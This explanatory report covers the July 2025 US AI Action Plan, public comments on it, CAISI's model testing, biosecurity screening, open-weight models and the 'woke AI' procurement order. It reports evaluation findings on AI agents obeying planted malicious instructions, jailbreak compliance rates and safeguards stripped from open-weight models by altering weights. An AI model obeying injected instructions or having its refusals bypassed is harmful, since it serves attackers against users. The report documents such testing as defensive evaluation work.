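# America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) and its three companion executive orders

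## Where did the Action Plan come from, and what did AI companies and safety groups ask for?

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists more than 90 actions on artificial intelligence that the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to take. President Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, covering "woke AI" in government, data center permits and the export of American AI systems.

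The plan has three parts, called pillars. The first, on innovation, is the longest. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists 15 headings under it, including deregulation, open models, research into the inner workings of AI systems and the government's own use of AI. The second pillar has eight headings on infrastructure (power, permits, chip factories, cybersecurity), and the third has seven on diplomacy and security, ranging from export promotion to biosecurity. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, shows that nearly every heading is followed by a short paragraph of reasoning and a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". Most bullets name the agency that should do the work.

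### Who wrote the plan, and what force it has

Three officials signed the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his second role as Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, calls them the authors.

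Dean Ball, a staff member, seems to have done most of the drafting, though the evidence comes largely from Ball himself. On leaving government in August 2025, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that Kratsios had asked him to join the administration and "lead the drafting". In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that he "personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. A biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation calls him the "primary staff drafter", while the trade outlet MeriTalk more cautiously credits him with "a large role". This is consistent with the three signatures, since senior officials routinely sign what their staff write. Ball would have had to work quickly, however, because he joined OSTP in mid-April and, by his own account, the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published version by late April.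 He said he had done most of his research before he arrived, but the office had also had the assignment since January, so others may have done earlier work. In June 2026, Ball announced that he would lead a new team at OpenAI, one of the companies that lobbied over the plan, as Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported.

The Action Plan binds nobody, unlike an executive order, which is a presidential instruction that federal agencies must follow within existing law. Ball told Statecraft that the plan contains no "shalls", and that he limited it to steps agencies could take with the legal powers and money they already had. OSTP cannot force them to take those steps, because it controls no budget and has no formal authority over other departments. CSET also notes that the plan's proposals are only proposals, and that they are limited to what the federal government can do with the tools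 it has.

That weak legal status gave Ball unusual freedom over the drafting. White House staff normally circulate a draft to every agency with a stake in it and negotiate until each one consents, and the three executive orders went through that process. For the plan, Ball sent each agency only the headings that concerned it and ran roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. Agencies saw the whole text only at the end and never had to approve more than their own bullets. He worried that wider circulation would cause leaks and delay. He also used AI models to simulate objections agencies might raise, so he could prepare answers.

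### From Biden's order to a call for comments

The plan replaced the AI policy that President Biden had set in October 2023 with Executive Order (EO) 14110. Among many other things, that order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the government. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed EO 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American dominance in AI the stated goal of federal policy and gave his advisors 180 days to write an action plan. They published it on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

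At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The plan's introduction repeats the line, as shown in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the name the plan uses. The companies and advocacy groups that wrote to OSTP in March knew it only as the AI Safety Institute, and several of them wrote partly to keep it from being shut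 down.

### Who answered, and how researchers counted the answers

OSTP opened a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on 6 February 2025 and closed it on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Kratsios said in a White House release that the volume showed Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

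Much of that interest was hostile, and most of it concerned copyright. The fullest count is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank. Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, and about 95 percent of those dealt with AI and copyright, often with its effect on artists. IFP judged more than 90 percent of the individual responses to be very short, negative and without policy substance. It attributed another 721 responses to organizations and does not explain the remaining 34 in its summary.

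IFP then used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations and to tag each with one or more of 20 topics. The most common tags were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. For the topics closest to its own interests IFP also published counts:

| Topic | Recommendations | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits, federal land for data centers, a bigger grid |
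| Security | 721 | Protection of model weights, security standards for AI labs |
| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform, retraining, AI teaching in schools |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard risk tests, incident reporting, interpretability research |
| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker security approval, common buying rules |
| Basic science | 462 | Research grants, computing for academics |
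| Export controls | 194 | More enforcement staff, new controls on chips |
| Open source | 156 | Funding for open models, study of their risks |

About one recommendation in eight concerned evidence of risk. These came disproportionately from outside the leading laboratories. IFP found that developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, tended to avoid that topic, along with ethics and civil rights, and to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. IFP gives no error rate for its use of AI to extract the recommendations, and a submission with 26 numbered requests weighs far more in the counts than one with a single firm demand.

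A second analysis, the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), tried to sort the comments by outlook. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and had a language model label the rest. The model assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. To check the method, the researchers compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on about 99 percent of the institution types and about 85 percent of the worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost less, then refined its instructions and corrected a few errors by hand.

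Two language models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The researchers did not check the labels against a sample coded by people. Their instructions also predetermined some of the results. They told the model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it framed American leadership as a matter of international competition, even if the writer also discussed risk governance. Almost any experienced lobbyist would use that frame in a consultation about American dominance, so the worldview labels reflect the commenters' choice of words at least as much as their beliefs.

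The two studies also differ on which comments count as substantive. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 comments, under 5 percent of the total, as unserious, off-topic or too vague, while IFP dismissed more than 8,000 individual comments as non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues' "civil society" group of 9,318 includes private citizens, universities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo, so its average outlook is mostly that of individuals angry about copyright. People who choose to write to a federal office are not a representative sample of Americans, though the paper describes the comments as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

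The number of comments was a poor guide to their influence. Ball told Statecraft that their usefulness was "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few helped him enormously, particularly specific and practical ones about electricity for data centers. Others raised matters he had never considered, such as the views of dairy farmers.

### What the companies and safety groups wanted

Several of the best-known organizations told OSTP to expect far more capable AI within Trump's term. Anthropic (2025) gave the most specific forecast, predicting "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use any interface available to a person at a computer, works alone on a problem for days or weeks, and controls laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy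 group, thought that broadly human-level systems might arrive within four years. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its vice president of global affairs, said that the American industry was approaching artificial general intelligence while China's government was determined to overtake it by 2030.

They wanted very different things from the government in response, including for the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute, build on the testing agreements it had signed with companies, and have NIST work with the intelligence agencies on national security evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do). Anthropic reported from its own testing that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download,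 had answered most of its questions about such weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic wanted developers to be legally required to test for critical national security risks only if the government first found that AI posed them.

Lehane proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department that might be a reimagined AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to federal contracts and protection from state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, like Anthropic, wanted a stronger institute. It also wanted the institute's findings to go directly to the National Security Council and OSTP.

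The institute's future divided the safety groups too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggested that the government could redirect the institute toward enforcing export controls, according to the group's summary of its own submission, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. This is an unusual request from a safety organization, but it fits the group's strategy. The group took its three aims of nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by its founder Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which relies heavily on chip controls to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

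**State law.** OpenAI's bargain depended on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Lehane complained that states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he wanted participating companies shielded from rules on frontier model security such as California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state law, so no action plan or executive order could grant the request. Carvão and colleagues report that Google and Meta also asked for preemption. In their summary, Google also wanted regulation in proportion to the risk of each use and favored published model documentation that would not expose trade secrets, while Meta promoted open models for government work. That summary calls for some caution, because the paper quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of a model could "collapse" the export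 control regime, where the text Anthropic posted has "significantly harm".

**Copyright.** OpenAI directly disagreed with most individual commenters on this issue. The American legal doctrine of fair use allows some unlicensed use of protected work, and Lehane argued that it covers training AI models, since models learn patterns from works and are not meant to reproduce them. He also argued that national security was at stake, because Chinese developers would use the data regardless, and if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to weigh in on domestic lawsuits where it saw important principles at stake, and to keep other countries from imposing stricter rules on American firms.

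In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and lift the caps on computing there. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and to lower the limit on what buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which was 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million. The safety groups mostly wanted tighter controls too. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to strengthen the rule and add identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted mandatory location verification on advanced chips.

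Companies and safety groups disagreed less about electricity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. OpenAI asked for a law, on the scale of the 1956 highway act, to build transmission lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power lines.

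The Future of Life Institute, which organized a well-known open letter on AI risk in 2023, asked for the strictest binding limits on developers. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) called for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. Every advanced system would need an off-switch that halts it automatically when it behaves dangerously and that only a person can reset. The most capable systems would also need a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps allowing it to run. The recommendations also included a whistleblower program for the industry and a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion.

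Van Beek had spent 20 years as an aide to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and he pitched these demands to his readers with some skill. He presented the moratorium as a way to protect the presidency from an out-of-control AI or a rival authority, and tied the persuasion ban to EO 14179's call for AI free of "engineered social agendas". The requests were still large, because a moratorium and a universal off-switch would have meant direct federal control over what companies build, and the administration's founding order on AI was about removing barriers.

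Americans for Responsible Innovation relied on tools the White House already had. Its 26 recommendations included requiring laboratories with federal contracts to demonstrate safeguards against the creation of biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It asked the administration to keep and strengthen the federal framework for synthesis screening, under which makers of custom DNA and RNA check customers' orders and identities. It also proposed a voluntary, confidential channel for reporting AI incidents. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers.

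The sharpest direct disagreement was over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta opposed any export controls on them, arguing that restrictions would help China. Van Beek wanted NIST to identify a small class of models too dangerous to share with adversaries, based on their potential for use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wanted export controls on that class, with no exception for open release. He wrote that Meta's terms of service prohibit dangerous uses but are unlikely to deter a foreign agent.

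## What does the plan say about evaluations, interpretability, biosecurity and open models, and what has been done?

The Action Plan kept the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center that several commenters had asked the administration to save, and gave it many tasks. CAISI appears in 17 of the plan's bullets, by a count of the text in AGORA, on matters from Chinese censorship to security standards for data centers. The plan's wording is firmest on biosecurity, where it tells agencies to impose a requirement on the laboratories they fund. On open models, it mostly asks agencies to hold meetings and improve access to computing.

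### Measurement and guidance for agencies

Two of the plan's headings deal with evaluations, for different purposes. "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" is about whether AI systems work reliably, particularly in regulated industries. It asks NIST to publish guidelines so that agencies can run their own tests, and CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. It also asks the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings where researchers can try out AI systems for farming, transportation or health care. It says regulators should, over time, "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, but it does not require developers to have their systems evaluated.

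NIST has done a fair amount of this work. Announcements from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include a paper on the statistics of language model evaluations (AI 800-3) and another on monitoring systems after release (AI 800-4). CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central buying office, evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to agencies.

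In July 2026 NIST opened a broader program called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program grades models on exclusive data. This helps because a model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

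Guidance on dangerous capabilities has come more slowly. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. It was the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the center released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can accomplish with a model than without one. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027, so it will not be final until at least 19 months after the plan.

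### Testing frontier models with their developers

The second heading on evaluations, about national security, warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American models are ahead, the plan argues, the dangers found in them indicate what adversaries will have later. It asks CAISI to lead tests of frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, keep the tests current, and help recruit leading AI researchers into government.

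CAISI has testing agreements with five AI developers. The AI Safety Institute signed those with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, MeriTalk reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Action Plan and orders from the commerce secretary. NIST reported that more than 40 evaluations had been completed by then.

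The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release. Developers may also hand over versions with weakened or missing safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is important for measuring risk because a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still be capable of helping, and a thief or a clever user might get past the refusal. However, the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to delay a release.

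The Action Plan had named CAISI as the lead for cyber evaluations, but in June 2026 Trump moved part of that work to other agencies. EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices the lead agencies must consult. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating mandatory licensing.

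CAISI is also short of money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Other staff have left too. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

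Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear the arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

The same story says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too broad, since the center released a model assessment in September and the uplift guidance in November. But as far as the summaries show, the individual models that NIST lists CAISI as assessing since the plan are all Chinese. The public has learned little about what CAISI found in the American models that companies gave it to test.

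### Testing Chinese models

The plan calls for CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It also calls for an assessment of the security risks of using adversaries' AI in the American economy, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger. CAISI should also track how capable foreign systems are and how widely people use them.

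CAISI published its first large study of this kind on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built for the purpose. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were handling for a user, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those running on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives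 as the American models did.

The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, so it has an interest in unflattering results for Chinese competitors, but its later reports have not been entirely negative. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek cost more for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

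CAISI describes its current methods most fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. For the capability tests, it compared GLM-5.2 with versions of American models that lacked their outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

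The gap between GLM-5.2 and the three American models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and the American models scored between 90.9 and 95.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and the American models scored between 60.7 and 80.1. Public tests may overstate the ability of a model that has trained on similar questions, or may be too easy to separate the best models. Either way, the difference in results supports the plan's request that the government build its own evaluations.

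CAISI has assessed a new Chinese model every few months:

| Model | Date of test or report | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | After its release in November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
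| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 in cyber ability, with a score of 32 percent |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The lags in the table come from different sets of tests, so they do not prove that China is catching up at any particular rate. The newest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, covered GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. Censorship and backdoors have received less attention, though the plan asked for both to be assessed. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on capability, agent security and safeguards, but none on censorship or backdoors.

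### Interpretability

The plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It says this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense or other work "where lives are at stake", and that breakthroughs in interpretability would let the government use AI more fully. Safety researchers often have a different purpose, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its users, but much of the research would be the same.

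The plan makes three recommendations on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems under human direction) and robustness against deliberate attacks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, should launch a technology program on these subjects with CAISI and NSF. The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, should prioritize them. Several agencies should also organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. Verbs such as "launch" are fairly firm, but the plan gives no budget, deadline or measure of success for any of the three recommendations.

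There is little public evidence of follow-through on interpretability. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for its January 2026 hearing on the plan, lists new money for remotely operated laboratories and open models but none for interpretability. For the research strategy, it mentions only a request for comments that NSF issued in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. DARPA may have funded work that the paper omits, because the committee was concentrating on the agencies it oversees and DARPA is part of the Defense Department. The announcements CAISI lists through November 2026 deal mostly with evaluations, security and standards, and none is plainly about interpretability.

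### Biosecurity

According to the plan, AI will help cure diseases but will also create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. The plan proposes safeguards at the step where a design becomes physical material. Few laboratories make long stretches of DNA themselves. Most send the sequence to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and mails it back.

When a researcher orders a gene from such a company, sequence screening software compares the sequence, piece by piece, with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a piece matches, a specialist examines it, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also does customer verification, checking that the buyer is who they claim to be, works for a real institution and has a plausible use for the material. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to order part of a virus, while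 a stranger with a residential address might not. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and alert the authorities.

Each check makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A newly designed sequence may be dangerous without closely resembling anything in the database, and then only the customer check can help. A buyer can also split a dangerous sequence among several companies so that no single order looks alarming. The plan therefore asks OSTP to convene government and industry to develop a way for companies to share data about suspicious customers. The plan's third biosecurity bullet, on national security evaluations, repeats word for word a bullet under the frontier models heading.

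The strongest recommendation would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers with robust screening, and to use only synthesis equipment that meets the same standard. The plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Under the framework that OSTP issued in 2024, funded researchers were to use suppliers that declared their own compliance. Declaring compliance is easy, but careful screening adds expenses that a careless competitor avoids. If the government checks compliance and can withhold grants, careless suppliers could lose many customers. The rule would not cover buyers without federal funding.

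Trump had already ordered much of this in EO 14292, signed on 5 May 2025. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework and required enforcement terms under which violators could lose federal funding. The deadline was 3 August, 11 days after the plan came out. In January 2026 the House Science Committee still described the screening requirement as a recommendation and mentioned no new framework. It pointed to the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which the committee had passed in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would have NIST support technical standards for screening. These would help define "robust" but would not by themselves require anyone to screen.

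### Open-weight models

The plan favors open models because startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics need access to a model's weights for many experiments. It also makes the strategic argument that open models could become global standards, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values".

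The plan's support for open models is mostly indirect. It calls for a financial market in computing power, so that a university could buy a short period of use without signing a long contract. It also calls for expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing and data, and for the Commerce Department to convene meetings on adoption by smaller businesses. It leaves the decision to release a model's weights to the developer. The section on open models does not mention misuse, although the plan discusses cyber and biological risks at length elsewhere.

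Some funding followed the plan. According to the House Science Committee, NSF announced an operations center for the research resource. NSF also committed $75 million, and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million, to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, will build open models for science. That is a useful sum for academic research, but it is small next to the market value of Z.ai alone, which was about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI.

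The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things to copies that other people have downloaded. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are, for example by altering the weights so that the model stops refusing.

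GLM-5.3 made the problem more urgent. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Anthropic researchers then tested it, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge, but CAISI's warning about altered weights is consistent with its findings. The paper also acknowledges that the model's abilities can help defenders. A two-week delay gives them a short head start but does not prevent misuse after the weights are released.

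Judging by CAISI's evidence, the United States does not lead in open models. The center judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released, and later ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Chinese models are also gaining users. According to NIST, DeepSeek's products were already contributing to a rapid rise in their global use in 2025. The advantages that the Action Plan lists for open models also apply to Chinese ones. A firm that runs one on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, though the model could still contain a backdoor.

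## What do the three executive orders require, and how have they been applied?

Unlike the Action Plan, the three executive orders bind federal agencies. EO 14319 restricts which language models agencies may buy, EO 14318 speeds up permits for large data centers, and EO 14320 helps American companies sell AI systems abroad. The orders affect companies mostly when they want something from the government, such as a contract, a permit or a loan.

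### "Woke AI" and the two principles

EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, opens with complaints about particular AI products. One image generator had changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. Trump blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which the order defines broadly to include distorted facts about race and sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

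Agency heads may now buy only language models that developers built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favor of dogmas "such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

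The order covers civilian and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It does not regulate models sold to anyone else, and its preamble says the government should hesitate to do so. It left the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to decide on exceptions for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. OMB exempted all of these systems, but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

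Agencies must require compliance with the principles in each new contract for a language model. The contract must also make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends it because the vendor did not comply and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order does not define decommissioning costs, but they could plausibly include removing the model and moving staff to a replacement.

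Vendors can comply fairly easily with the part of the neutrality principle that requires transparency about ideological judgments. The order told OMB to let them do so by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and users often cannot see it. The order also told OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

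### OMB's guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to write the guidance and issued it three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it, while the order has no end date.

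For every language model it buys, an agency must ask for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other resources for users;
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers commonly publish most of this already. An agency can ask for more, such as system prompts, content filters and bias test results, if its planned use calls for it. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that includes American states as well as the European Union.

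OMB's guidance exempts models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source license, though agencies should check them before use. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work.

Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The text supports both criticisms. Vendors or developers write the documents that agencies must collect, and the guidance does not require independent testing. Agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before using an option to extend one. OMB also did not repeat the term on decommissioning costs, so an official relying only on the guidance could miss it.

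### A biased chatbot, hidden and disclosed

Suppose the Labor Department buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about pay. The vendor uses a secret system prompt to instruct the chatbot to argue that a higher minimum wage does more good than harm, a contested claim.

The vendor has violated the neutrality principle, because it deliberately encoded a judgment that users did not ask for and cannot see. If the chatbot also leaves out credible studies that found job losses, it probably fails the truth-seeking principle too. But the department might not find out before buying, because system prompts are not among the four things agencies must request. OMB suggests that chatbots for the public may need more documentation, and a careful official would ask for the prompt. Otherwise, the department would depend on someone noticing the slant and reporting it. The department could then tell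 the vendor to fix the chatbot and, if the vendor refused, end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning.

If the vendor prints the whole system prompt on the chatbot's opening page, users can readily see the judgment, so the vendor no longer breaks the rule against hidden judgments. Giving the prompt only to the department might not be enough, since the end users are members of the public.

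It is less clear whether the disclosed chatbot is a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, since its instructions still favor one side. The order describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which suggests that disclosure is enough. But disclosure would not excuse false or misleading answers about the evidence, because the truth-seeking principle has no exception for disclosure. The department could also decide that it does not want a chatbot that argues for one side.

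### Contract clauses since the guidance

The same disclosed chatbot would break the Energy Department's standard terms for AI contracts. The department sent its contracting officers a clause containing these terms on 8 May 2026, almost two months after OMB's deadline for new procedures. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids an AI system to promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The covering letter's definition of neutrality also allows judgments that users can readily see, but the clause that binds contractors omits this exception.

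The clause is stricter than OMB's minimum in other ways. Contractors must test for bias, check each year that their systems still comply, and give notice before making changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. They must fix systematic bias at their own expense. If they do not, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract. The clause reserves other legal remedies but, like OMB's guidance, does not mention decommissioning costs. It does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organizations manage the department's national laboratories.

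A clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed in March 2026 could affect far more purchases. It would apply to GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts that agencies across the government use. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman called the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define contractors' obligations when they use AI in federal work. The firm noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

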